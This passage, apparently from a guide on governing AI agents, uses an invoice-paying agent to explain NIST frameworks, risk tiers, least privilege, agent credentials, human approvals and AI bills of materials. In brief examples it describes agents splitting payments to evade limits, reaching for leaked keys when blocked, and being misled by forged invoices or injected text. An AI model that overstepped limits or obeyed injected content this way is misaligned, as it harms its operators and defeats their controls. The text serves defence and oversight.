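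The security overlays would help deployers more. NIST maintains a catalogue of security and privacy controls, SP 800-53, which US federal agencies have to use. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. For the invoice agent, an overlay could turn the principle of limited permissions into specific controls on accounts, access and logging.

NIST presented the concept for its AI control overlays in August 2025 under the name COSAiS, and proposed five use cases, including single agents and groups of agents. It aimed to publish the first draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 NIST (2026) circulated an annotated outline, but it covered predictive AI, such as credit scoring systems. On 20 October NIST renamed the project COSIS, to fit the executive order on "super intelligence". At the beginning of December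 the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed both agent overlays as proposals and had no draft of either. A vendor therefore cannot truthfully claim to follow NIST's agent overlay.

NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page says only that the revision is in progress, although some websites have announced an "AI RMF 2.0". The changes known so far have little to do with agents. According to the current online version of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a White House plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. This will presumably affect Govern 3.1, on diverse teams, and Map 1.2, on demographic diversity. Contracts that mention the framework should state the version, since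 the numbering may also change.

NIST has made more progress on narrower subjects. In their March replies, Anthropic and Microsoft both said that existing federal definitions of a security incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May with more than 400 participants, and *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026) lists an update of the agency's incident-response guidelines as future work. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a NIST series on agent identity. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, with a new index of attacks on agents. The draft is open for comment until 18 December, but a company could already draw on it for ideas for its own tests.

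The University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity has moved faster, publishing a 67-page profile for agents by Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four colleagues in February 2026. They argue that methods centred on the model cannot deal adequately with systems that make independent decisions and pursue sub-goals, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). For example, if someone tells the invoice agent to clear the backlog by the end of the month, it might split an invoice for 9,000 euros into two payments of 4,500, each below the limit. Every step would look correct in a test of the model's accuracy.

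The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has also drafted a profile for agents. Companies can use either of these now, but neither comes from NIST, so a company that says it follows the AI RMF may not have looked at them.

### Whether anyone can fail the framework

The AI RMF sets no thresholds, so its critics say that nobody can fail it. Suppose two companies use the invoice agent and run the same test, in which it pays 10 of 50 invoices with false bank details. Each company expects about 20 such invoices a year from real fraudsters, so it can expect to pay about four of them, at a cost of up to 20,000 euros.

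The first company has set its tolerance at 10,000 euros a year, so under Measure 2.6 it should not launch the agent in this form. The second has set its tolerance at 200,000 euros a year and can go ahead. Both have determined and documented a tolerance, as Map 1.5 requires, and compared their results with it. Both can truthfully say they are aligned with the framework, although the second is about to run an agent that pays one in five forged invoices. A third company could leave out Measure 2.6, since users may choose which subcategories to apply.

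An organisation can fail the framework by not doing the work it requires, but it can hardly fail on how safe the result is. For example, a company that claims to meet all 72 subcategories but has no register of its AI systems has made a false claim, and anyone with access to its records can show this.

Defenders of the framework reply that a single pass mark would make no sense across so many uses. Their argument seems right to me, if incomplete. An accuracy of 99.9% would be more than enough for sorting newsletters but alarming for drug doses.

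NIST's more recent work follows the same reasoning. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), NIST released a draft method in August 2026 for organisations to build their own AI evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests.

Defenders add that profiles and controls can supply the detail. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, which belongs to its separate Cybersecurity Framework, gives each subcategory a priority from 1 to 3, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. Saxton (2026), a private author, matched all 72 AI RMF subcategories to a set of specific controls in *NIST AI RMF 1.0* and found that the controls met 47 directly and 25 in part. Those figures are one author's judgement of how well two texts correspond, so they do not show that a company using all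 the controls would stop a forged invoice.

The reason NIST sets no thresholds doesn't help someone who has to rely on another company's claim to follow the AI RMF. The company making the claim chose or wrote the documents that contain the thresholds, and NIST has not yet published even the controls for agents. NIST also does not certify anyone against the AI RMF, whereas an outside body can certify a management system under ISO/IEC 42001.

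Without supporting records, a company's claim of alignment therefore shows little more than that it knows the framework and is willing to be associated with it. Records can show that a named person was responsible, that the company set a tolerance before launch, and that it compared test results with that tolerance. A buyer should ask for those records, the version of the framework, and a list of the subcategories the company left out.

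If the claim comes from a vendor, the buyer should look at the tolerance first. The vendor will have based it on its own losses, but the buyer loses the money when the invoice agent pays a fraudster.

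## Setting an agent's risk tier, permissions and human approvals

A company with several agents cannot give all of them equal attention, so it usually sorts them into risk tiers. The tier determines how tightly the company limits an agent, how thoroughly it tests the agent and how often a person steps in. The tiers should reflect the damage an agent could do, not how advanced its model is. The OCC's framework for bank examiners uses this approach, which also works outside banking.

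### The OCC's framework

The OCC groups sixteen components into six pillars. The right-hand column applies them to the invoice agent.

| Pillar | What it covers | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the agent may carry out | Paying invoices that match an order |
| Risk | The consequences if an action is wrong | Money sent to a fraudster |
| Control | Measures that prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions | Payment limits, restricted access, approvals |
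| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable | The head of accounts payable and the finance director |
| Resilience | Detecting and containing failures while work continues | Cutting off the agent and paying by hand |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Test results and internal audits |

Under the framework's overarching principle, a bank could tighten its controls as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse become more serious. The bank may classify each use by those consequences, by the "transfer of agency" (roughly, how much of the decision the bank hands over) and by the degree of human oversight. Morrison Foerster lists other factors from the framework, including whether an action can be reversed, the sensitivity of the data, the breadth of the agent's permissions and which other systems depend on the agent.

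None of this binds a bank. The OCC does not expect banks to use the document to assess their own AI, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and a bank need not define a separate risk appetite for it. An OCC rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, bars examiners from formally criticising a bank for "non-compliance" with supervisory guidance, though they may cite it as an example of sound practice.

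Banks still have good reason to prepare for examiners' questions about AI. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI in every routine examination and ask about technical limits, human review and emergency shutdown. In PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026), a lawyer advises banks to check their controls, especially where agents can change account records or execute transactions. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have published questions and risk tiers for their own examiners.

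### Assigning a tier

A company outside banking could manage with three tiers of its own. The low tier is for agents whose mistakes are inexpensive and easy to undo. The middle tier is for agents whose mistakes could lose the company significant money or time but can be corrected. The high tier is for agents that can cause serious harm that nobody can reliably reverse.

The invoice agent belongs in the high tier. Two wrong payments at its limit would use up the finance director's yearly tolerance of 10,000 euros. The company may never recover money sent to a fraudster, and the agent completes these payments without a person involved. An agent that drafts letters for employees could be in the low tier if it cannot send them.

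Human oversight is the most awkward of the OCC's three criteria. Suppose a company moves the invoice agent down a tier because an employee approves every payment, and the lower tier requires less testing. The company then relies on that employee to catch problems that the omitted tests might have found. It is more prudent to choose the tier as if there were no human oversight, and to treat approval as one of the controls that tier requires.

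The tier also has to reflect what the agent could do with its access, even if nobody has asked it to. An agent that only reports on unpaid invoices belongs in the high tier if its login also lets it make payments.

### Limiting what the agent can do

The company should start by listing each tool and everything the agent's account allows it to do with that tool. Software vendors often bundle permissions, so the account may allow much more than the task requires.

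| Tool | What a standard account might allow | What the invoice agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Reading, sending, forwarding and deleting any message | Reading the invoice inbox and replying to known suppliers |
| Purchase-order database | Reading and changing orders | Reading orders |
| Payment system | Making payments, adding payees, changing limits | Making payments to existing payees |

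Removing everything outside the last column applies the principle of least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the access its task requires. This is fairly easy for the invoice agent because its task is narrow. It is harder for a general office assistant. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to define least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need. A company can begin with read-only access and add a permission when a refused request shows that the agent needs it. The agent will fail more often in the first weeks, but the company will know why it added each permission.

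The company needs more than one limit on amounts, because the 5,000-euro limit applies to each payment and does not restrict how many the agent makes. The earlier figure of 800,000 euros a day assumed the usual 160 payments, but a faulty loop or an attacker could produce thousands. If the average payment is 1,000 euros, a normal day comes to 160,000 euros, and the company could set a daily cap of 200,000. That is still twenty times the finance director's tolerance for a whole year, so the cap would limit a large loss but not keep it within the tolerance. The payment system should also add up all payments against the same purchase order and send a person any payment that would take the total above 5,000 euros. Otherwise the agent could split a large invoice into smaller payments.

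The company should then separate reversible from irreversible actions. The agent can look up orders and draft emails freely, but it cannot take back an email it has sent, and a euro instant payment reaches the other account within about ten seconds. A delay can make such actions reversible for a while. If the payment system holds the agent's payments and releases them together at four o'clock, an employee can cancel any of them before then. The delay will make little difference to suppliers who already wait 30 days for their money.

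Some changes that look reversible aren't in practice. An employee can correct a supplier's bank details in seconds but cannot undo payments made while the details were wrong. The agent should therefore have no permission to edit supplier bank details.

Finally, every permission needs an expiry date. The agent's access to the payment system might lapse after six months unless its owner renews it. Without an expiry date, an agent from a forgotten pilot project may keep its access for years. Renewal also prompts the owner to review the agent's permissions, although this achieves little if the owner renews them all without reading the list.

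### Giving the agent its own identity

The quickest way to connect the invoice agent to the payment system is to give it an employee's login. The system then records the agent's payments as that employee's, and if one goes wrong, the employee may be unable to prove who made it. The company also cannot block the agent without blocking the employee.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, calls credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts". It argues that each agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. The post also warns against long-lived API keys, which programs use much like passwords. Anyone who obtains such a key can use it, and developers often leave keys in configuration files and logs. Agents increase this risk because an agent that hits an obstacle may look for another route and find one of these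 keys. Least privilege for one agent therefore also depends on how well the company protects its other credentials.

Short-lived tokens are safer. A token is a digital pass that a program presents with each request, and OAuth 2.0, a common standard for granting limited access, defines how systems issue them. For the invoice agent, the process could work like this:

1. The head of accounts payable authorises the agent to pay matched invoices of up to 5,000 euros until 30 June.
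2. The agent proves its identity to the company's authorisation server with its own credentials.
3. The server issues a token that names the agent and the person it acts for. The token works only in the payment system and expires after ten minutes.
4. The payment system checks the token, the amount and the payee before it accepts the payment.

An extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties the token to a secret key the agent holds, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

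The authorisation in the first step is a delegation, and the company needs a record of it. NHIMG's *AIMS and agent identity*, which summarises a draft standard, lists three things to preserve: who authorised the delegation, what the agent may do under it and when it ends. Delegation becomes harder to follow when one agent passes work to another. If the invoice agent hands a disputed invoice to a second agent, the second agent might need to read the order but shouldn't be able to pay. According to NIST, a specification called Transaction Tokens is meant to carry this information along the chain and help ensure authority shrinks at each step.

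The NIST concept paper proposes a project on identifying agents, authorising them, recording delegation, logging their actions and tracking the data they receive. It covers agents inside an organisation, which can control both the agent and the systems it reaches, and leaves outside agents for later. Booth and colleagues plan a practice guide with working examples built from commercial products. Most of the paper consists of questions, including how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action and how to link its identity to the person who approved it. The blog series, which draws on the replies, is more definite about existing standards but doesn't give a company a finished design to copy.

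Valid credentials show which agent requested a payment and under whose authority, but not whether the payment is right. An agent deceived by a forged invoice can present a valid token and ask to pay the fraudster.

### Approval before the action and supervision during it

Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC's framework describes two main ways for people to oversee an agent. With a "human in the loop", a person reviews and approves an action before the agent carries it out. With a "human on the loop", a person monitors the agent and has the authority and practical ability to intervene.

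Supervision takes less staff time, but supervisors often can't intervene in practice. The invoice agent makes 160 payments in an eight-hour day, or one every three minutes. A supervisor who examined each one would have no time for anything else and, if payments were instant, would still be too late to stop them. Supervision therefore needs a delay, such as the hold until four o'clock, and alerts for unusual payments. The supervisor also needs permission to stop the agent without first proving that something is wrong.

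Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. The article does not generally require anyone to approve each action, so supervision can be enough. For most uses of remote biometric identification, however, two people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it.

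Article 14 will cover the screening agent from the earlier example but not the invoice agent. A recruiter who is asked to approve the screening agent's top five candidates, and sees only those five, can reject any of them but cannot notice a good applicant whom the agent ranked fortieth. Effective oversight would require the recruiter to read some of the applications the agent left out.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This is a modest requirement, given how strong the bias can be.

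### How well people check machines

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had an automated aid that announced most events but missed a few. For the events the aid missed, students without it responded correctly 97% of the time, compared with only 59% for students who had it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and the researchers had said the gauges were reliable.

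Professionals make mistakes similar to those of students in a simulator, who have little at stake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

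Rare errors are especially easy to miss. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Checking an invoice differs from searching a picture, so the exact rates may not apply. But forged invoices are much rarer than one in a hundred, and an employee who has approved thousands of genuine payments has little reason to expect the next invoice to be forged.

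Less evidence exists about approval fatigue with agents. NIST warns that agents that make too many requests teach users to click "allow" without thinking, by analogy with attacks that flood people with login prompts until they accept one. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. That figure is consistent with the warning but does not prove it, because most of the requests may have been harmless. To measure fatigue, a researcher would need to know how many harmful requests users approved.

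Neither training nor a second approver fully prevents automation bias. In a later simulator study, *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that training people about the bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed, but not the number of events they missed when the automation did not announce them. Teams of two did no better than people working alone. Two approvers who check separately may do better, but each may assume that the other has looked carefully.

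Reducing the number of requests is more promising. In Anthropic's internal use, confining Claude Code to a restricted area of the computer, where it could work without asking, cut permission prompts by 84%. Employees also need enough information to judge each request. If the approval screen shows only the agent's summary, such as "invoice matches order, pay 1,840 euros", the employee can do little except agree. The screen should also show the original invoice, the order and the bank details on record, and ideally the employee should compare them before seeing the agent's conclusion.

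### Approvals for the invoice agent

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that fraudsters send the company about 20 forged invoices a year and the agent would pay four of them. Suppose also that 5% of its payments are above 2,500 euros, that 1% go to a new or recently changed bank account, and that a person checking a forged invoice misses it 30% of the time, as in the search experiment. The table compares four rules, assuming each check takes three minutes. The last column shows the expected loss if every forged invoice is for as much as the rules allow, up to 5,000 euros.

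| What a person checks | Checks per year | Checks per working day | Time per day | Expected yearly loss, in euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every payment | 40,000 | 160 | 8 hours | 6,000 |
| A random 10% | 4,000 | 16 | 48 minutes | 18,600 |
| Payments above 2,500 euros | 2,000 | 8 | 24 minutes | up to 10,000 |
| Payments to new or changed accounts | 400 | 1.6 | about 5 minutes | 6,000 |

With no checks, the loss would be 20,000 euros. Checking everything brings the loss within the finance director's tolerance but requires a full-time employee, who would probably miss more than 30% after a few months. The random sample barely helps, because nine out of ten forged invoices never reach the checker. The amount threshold does better, but a fraudster who learns of it can ask for 2,490 euros, so the loss in this row could reach the whole 10,000.

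The last rule suits this fraud because a forged invoice that redirects a payment has to name a new account. All four forgeries therefore reach an employee, who has only a hundredth as many payments to check. About one in a hundred of those payments is fraudulent, instead of one in ten thousand, which should make the employee more alert. The employee can also spend ten minutes on each and phone the supplier on a number from the company's own records, never the one on the invoice. These checks take 16 minutes a day and should catch many forgeries that look perfect on screen.

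The rule does not catch duplicate payments, or invoices from a genuine supplier for goods that never arrived. The random sample helps with these cases, and the employee can check it after payment because its purpose is to measure how often the agent goes wrong. If the agent made one error in every thousand payments, a sample of 4,000 would contain about four errors.

The payment system has to apply the rule. If the agent decides which accounts count as new, the text of a forged invoice could cause it to treat a new account as an existing one.

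The company can test its approvers as well as its agent. It might add 50 forged test invoices a year to the approval queue, block their payment, and count how many the employees reject. If they reject 45, the detection rate is 90%, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 78% to 97%. If they reject only 25, the company should tighten the agent's limits and stop relying on the approvals.

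## Listing an agent's components in an AI bill of materials

A company can limit an agent's tools only if it knows what they are. It also needs to know which model, instructions and software the agent uses. An AI bill of materials (AI BOM) is a machine-readable list of these parts. It extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), which software suppliers have used for years.

### What a software bill of materials leaves out

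A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the name, version and supplier of each piece of software in a product, and often its licence and a hash. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, so two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. The entry for a library that reads PDF invoices might be "pdf-reader, version 4.2.1, MIT licence", followed by its hash.

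This is enough for a product that consists of ordinary code. But SBOM standards cannot meaningfully describe datasets, trained models or fine-tuned models, as *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba et al., 2026) points out. An SBOM for the invoice agent would include the library that sends requests to the hosted model, but not the model or the system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions. The SBOM would stay the same even if someone changed "pay invoices that match the order" to "pay invoices that roughly match the order".

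Outside tools are another gap in the bill of materials. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard in which a program called an MCP server offers the agent tools and describes each one in ordinary language. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) emphasises that these descriptions affect how the agent plans and which tools it calls, so a reviewer needs to see the descriptions as well as the installed package's name. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "Agent Bill of Materials" that also covers model weights, system prompts, initial memory and tool servers, but presents it only as a concept.

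### The G7's minimum elements

On 12 May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published 50 "minimum elements" for an AI bill of materials (AI BOM), grouped into seven clusters. The cybersecurity agencies of all seven G7 countries wrote them with the European Commission to add to the normal elements of a software bill of materials (SBOM).

| Cluster | Examples of elements | For the invoice agent |
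|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Author of the list, timestamp, digital signature | Written by the agent's builder on 1 December |
| System-level properties | Components, data flow, intended application area | Emails go to the model provider, payment requests to the payment provider |
| Models | Name, version, producer, hash, licence, training methods | The hosted model and its dated version |
| Datasets | Provenance, sensitivity, licence | Supplier contracts that the agent can search |
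| Infrastructure | Software and hardware needed to run the system | Libraries and the server that runs the scaffolding |
| Security properties | Security controls, certifications, known vulnerabilities | Payment limits and filters against prompt injection |
| Key performance indicators | Security metrics, uptime, response time | Results of attack tests |

The working group states that the elements are not mandatory. They may still appear in contracts and security questionnaires, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). The firm also notes that the elements overlap with the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires from providers of high-risk systems. The builder of a screening agent could therefore use much of the same information for both.

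The group considered adding an element for a system's autonomy, which could help a company estimate the damage from a compromised system. It decided against this because countries may deal with autonomy differently, for example through safety requirements. As a result, a version of the invoice agent that only drafts payments and one that makes them could have nearly identical AI BOMs. The builder could mention human approvals under "security controls", but the elements don't specifically include these approvals, the system prompt, or what each tool allows the agent to do.

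In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) make two other criticisms of the list. They argue that optional elements cannot serve as a minimum, and that some elements, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. Friedman is not a neutral critic, because he led the US government's work on SBOMs, which the memo presents as the model. But the second criticism is easy to confirm. One supplier could write "payment limits" under security controls and another "access controls in line with company policy", and software could not compare the two.

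Friedman and Leiserson suggest starting with about twenty fields, mostly basic facts that identify models and datasets and show where they came from. This would make AI BOMs easier to produce and compare, but the invoice agent's owner would learn even less from them about what the agent can do.

### What SPDX and CycloneDX can express

The G7 elements describe what to record, and a company also needs a file format that other people's software can read. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software security nonprofit OWASP.

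SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, added one profile for AI models and another for datasets. Rajbahadur and colleagues, several of whom helped write the profiles, report that the working group considered 103 possible fields and kept 36, most of them optional. A model's entry can include its known biases, limitations and energy use, and a dataset's entry can include the collection method and whether the data include sensitive personal information. SPDX also records typed relationships, such as which dataset a model was trained on.

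The working group deferred agents and prompts to version 3.1. SPDX announced the first release candidate for that version in January 2026. According to *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026), the release candidate adds a profile for cloud services and raises the number of relationship types from 59 to 76. Bennet, who co-chairs the group responsible for the AI and dataset profiles, lists security use cases for agents as work for the second release candidate.

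CycloneDX has covered AI since version 1.5, released in June 2023. Its machine-learning BOM treats a model as a component and can attach a model card, a short description of the model's purpose, performance and limits. CycloneDX also has entries for outside services and the data they receive, which suits an agent that uses a hosted model. Users can add their own properties. For example, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) uses the format to record the declared permissions and known vulnerabilities of "skills", which are packaged capabilities that an agent can load. OWASP's *AgBOM with CycloneDX* sketches an entry for a finance agent, but OWASP marks the page as a work in progress.

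| What the company wants to record | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses a certain model | Yes | Yes |
| The model was trained on a certain dataset | Yes, as a typed relationship | Yes, in the model card |
| The agent depends on an outside payment service | Only as a general dependency | Yes, as a service and a dependency |
| The agent may pay up to 5,000 euros without approval | Only as a comment or extension | Only as a custom property |

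The last row matters most for the invoice agent. A custom property keeps the information, but a customer's software may not be able to interpret it, and so won't send an alert if the limit changes to 50,000 euros.

CycloneDX 2.0 should help with documenting agents in an AI bill of materials. It has been announced for autumn 2026, and the standards body Ecma International is expected to approve it in December. It describes an agent's declared behaviour, including what the agent may do, which tools it may call and where it needs human approval, and separately records what the agent is observed to do.

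In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) tried to measure how much existing kinds of BOM leave out by scoring each on 16 types of information. They gave SBOMs 1 point, AI BOMs 1.5, machine-learning BOMs 2 and their own format 14. These scores are weak evidence of the older formats' quality, because Dutta and Moharir chose the 16 types themselves and 13 of them cover things like tools, memory and approvals. Their list is more useful as a reminder of what to add, including the scope of an agent's credentials and whether anyone logs its actions.

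### A bill of materials for the invoice agent

Suppose the company builds the invoice agent itself on a hosted model. It gives the agent a retrieval index, a searchable collection of supplier contracts, so that the scaffolding can add relevant passages to the hosted model's input. A small open-weight model that the company has downloaded searches the index.

In the table below, "hash" means the company has the file and can check that nobody has changed it. "Attested" means a supplier has stated what the component is and the company has to trust the statement. "Unknown" means the company has neither the file nor a supplier's statement.

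| Component | What the company records | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Provider, name and dated version | Attested |
| Training data of the hosted model | "Not disclosed" | Unknown |
| System prompt | Version 14 | Hash |
| Retrieval index | 3,200 contracts, as of 1 December | Hash |
| Search model | Name, version, licence | Hash |
| Purchase-order tool server | The company's own build | Hash |
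| Mailbox tool server | Email provider and version | Attested |
| Payment tool server | Payment provider and version | Attested |
| Software behind the two outside servers | "Not disclosed" | Unknown |
| 140 libraries | Names, versions, licences | Hash |

The G7 working group wants whoever writes an AI BOM to enter "unknown" for a model's hash if they have no access to the model file. This applies to every model that runs only on its provider's servers. A company using such a model can still record the version the provider reports, but should not claim to have verified it.

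The company can check 144 of the 149 entries (97%) by hash, but that percentage is misleading because the other five include the model that decides on payments and the server that makes them. A buyer who sees a high percentage should ask which components can't be checked this way.

A matching hash also shows only that a component is the one the company approved. If a fraudster had slipped a false contract into the retrieval index before 1 December, the hash would still match every day. Similarly, a digital signature on a statement from the payment provider proves who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the provider could still be wrong.

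The company can verify part of what the outside servers do by storing a hash of the tool descriptions that the payment server sends and having the scaffolding stop the agent if the descriptions change. This would catch a new description such as "pays any account", but not a change in the code behind an unchanged description.

### How a company uses the list

The most common use of an AI BOM is finding affected systems when someone discovers a vulnerability. If version 4.2.1 of pdf-reader turns out to let a crafted invoice run code on the server, a company with 30 agents can search their AI BOMs and find within minutes which agents use that version. Without the AI BOMs, it would have to ask every team. The same search works for a compromised open-weight model or a contaminated dataset, if the AI BOMs list them.

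*SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (Radanliev, Maple and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 95% of the vulnerabilities in listed components are not exploitable in the finished product, for instance because the product never runs the faulty code. Suppliers can report this in a machine-readable Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement. Without these statements, a company using AI BOMs may spend most of its time investigating false alarms.

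Licence checks are simpler. The search model's licence might allow research but not commercial use, in which case the company has to replace the model or buy a different licence. SPDX has separate fields for the licence a supplier declares and the one a reviewer concludes is correct, because suppliers sometimes declare the wrong one.

The list also helps detect drift, meaning differences between the approved agent and the running one. The company could keep the approved AI BOM, generate a new one every night and compare the two. If a fourth tool server appeared on 9 January, the agent's owner would see it the next morning and could decide whether the change needs a new approval.

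Dutta and Moharir tested this kind of comparison on descriptions of 13 open-source agents. They made 33 changes to the descriptions, such as adding a tool, widening a permission, removing an approval or switching off logging. Their program found and correctly classified all 33, which was expected because they made the changes in the same structured files that the program compared. If an administrator gave the invoice agent's account permission to add payees and nobody updated the AI BOM, the program would not detect the change.

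The nightly list should therefore come from the running systems as far as possible. The company can query the payment system for the agent's account permissions instead of copying them from a configuration file.

### Where the list stops matching the agent

Hosted models are the hardest components to list accurately. If the provider replaces the model behind a name such as "standard", the AI BOM will still look correct. A dated version name helps, but the customer cannot use a hash to check that the model matches it.

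The company could run the same 200 old invoices through the agent every night, with payments blocked. If only one or two decisions usually differ between runs and suddenly 15 do, something has probably changed. But the test could easily miss a small change, or one that affects only forged invoices.

An agent can also gain tools while it is running. An MCP server sends the agent a list of tools when they connect, so a server that offered two tools on the day of approval could later offer a third. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that some agents start, act with delegated authority and disappear once their task is complete, and that an AI BOM cannot capture such a system's state at a given moment. A company can limit the problem by having the scaffolding reject any tool that isn't on the approved list. The AI BOM then works as a control as well as a record, although the agent may fail when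 a supplier legitimately renames a tool.

AI bills of materials often omit training data altogether. Friedman and Leiserson write that many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data as a trade secret. Rajbahadur and colleagues add that even ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two of the best-known public image datasets, lack complete information about their sources.

Friedman and Leiserson want suppliers to record such gaps as "known unknowns". This is better than an empty field, which could also mean that nobody asked. The gap is tolerable for the invoice agent, because the company can test directly whether the agent pays forged invoices. It is more serious for the screening agent, because the training data could have taught the model a bias that the company doesn't know to test for.

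Finally, the list goes out of date. If the agent's builder releases a new version every two weeks but writes the AI BOM by hand once a quarter, the list will be wrong for about eleven weeks out of thirteen. The builder should generate the AI BOM automatically with every release. The retrieval index can also change between releases, whenever someone adds a contract, so the company needs a new hash each time.

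### How complete the generated lists are

Programs that generate AI BOMs from source code differ widely in what they find. In *AgentFlow*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran four of these programs on 100 open-source agent projects, 20 for each of five popular agent frameworks. They sampled small and large projects and counted the components and links in each program's output. "Tools" in the table includes skills and MCP servers.

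| Program | All entries | Agents | Tools | Links between agents and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusera | 3,615 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drako | 971 | 141 | 194 | 0 |
| Cisco | 141 | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| AgentFlow | 2,295 | 784 | 565 | 403 |

Trusera produced the longest lists, but they were mostly software packages and models and contained no agents or tools. Drako found many tools but did not record which agent could use them. If a company ran the invoice agent alongside an agent that answers suppliers' questions, a list that didn't link tools to agents would show two agents and a payment tool. A reviewer could not tell whether the second agent can make payments.

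Wang and colleagues developed AgentFlow and judged the other programs by the kinds of link AgentFlow was designed to find. The table also contains counts, not error rates, and some of the entries may be wrong.

A second experiment gives some idea of AgentFlow's accuracy. Wang and colleagues used it to look for agents in which untrusted text could reach a powerful tool, then read the code behind 100 of its warnings. They confirmed 73. Most of the 27 false alarms involved a real path to a tool that was less dangerous than AgentFlow had classified it. Among 100 agents with powerful tools but no warning, they found nine risks that AgentFlow had missed.

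AgentFlow needs Python source code written with one of the five frameworks. A company that buys the invoice agent ready-made usually doesn't have its source code, so it must rely on the vendor to generate the list. It can at least ask which program the vendor used. The G7 includes this among its metadata elements.

Source code also contains only part of the information a bill of materials needs. Rajbahadur and colleagues report that a large multinational software company tested the SPDX fields on its own AI projects in 2024. The fields covered everything on the company's internal ethics and legal checklists, but for models from other suppliers, automatic searches of public sources could fill in only 40% of the fields. People have to find the rest or mark it as unknown.

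### Following the agent while it runs

Several researchers want to replace the fixed list with one that updates as the system runs. Radanliev and colleagues designed a run-time AI BOM with three parts. The first reconstructs the approved software environment, the second tracks which components the system loads and how they change, and the third assesses whether a known vulnerability is exploitable under those conditions. They added fields for this information to CycloneDX and SPDX.

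In the paper's tests, this design captured run-time dependencies better than three established tools for recording how software produced a result, with little computing overhead. However, the tests used data-analysis software, and the three "agents" in the design follow fixed policies and do not learn. Tracking dependencies that a program loads while it runs is similar to tracking tools that an AI agent discovers, but the results don't show that the design would detect a new payment tool.

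*Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) separates the approved configuration from individual runs. Each prompt, model, tool and agent has its own version that nobody can edit, and a baseline records which versions belong together. If a payment server changes, for example, the software follows the recorded dependencies to find every component that the change could affect.

Quessadda-Vial also proves that this process always ends and gives the same result regardless of the order in which the software checks the components. Each component has a status from a finite, ordered scale, such as "unaffected", "needs review" and "blocked". The process must end because a change can only move a status up the scale, and no status can rise forever. The proof assumes that the recorded dependencies are complete, so a missing link between the invoice agent and the payment server would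 lead to the wrong result.

Quessadda-Vial built a working version in Python and translated configurations from three agent frameworks into it, keeping the information needed for approvals and impact analysis. The evaluation used selected scenarios, so nobody yet knows how well the approach works in a company with hundreds of agents that change every week.

### Who should create the demand

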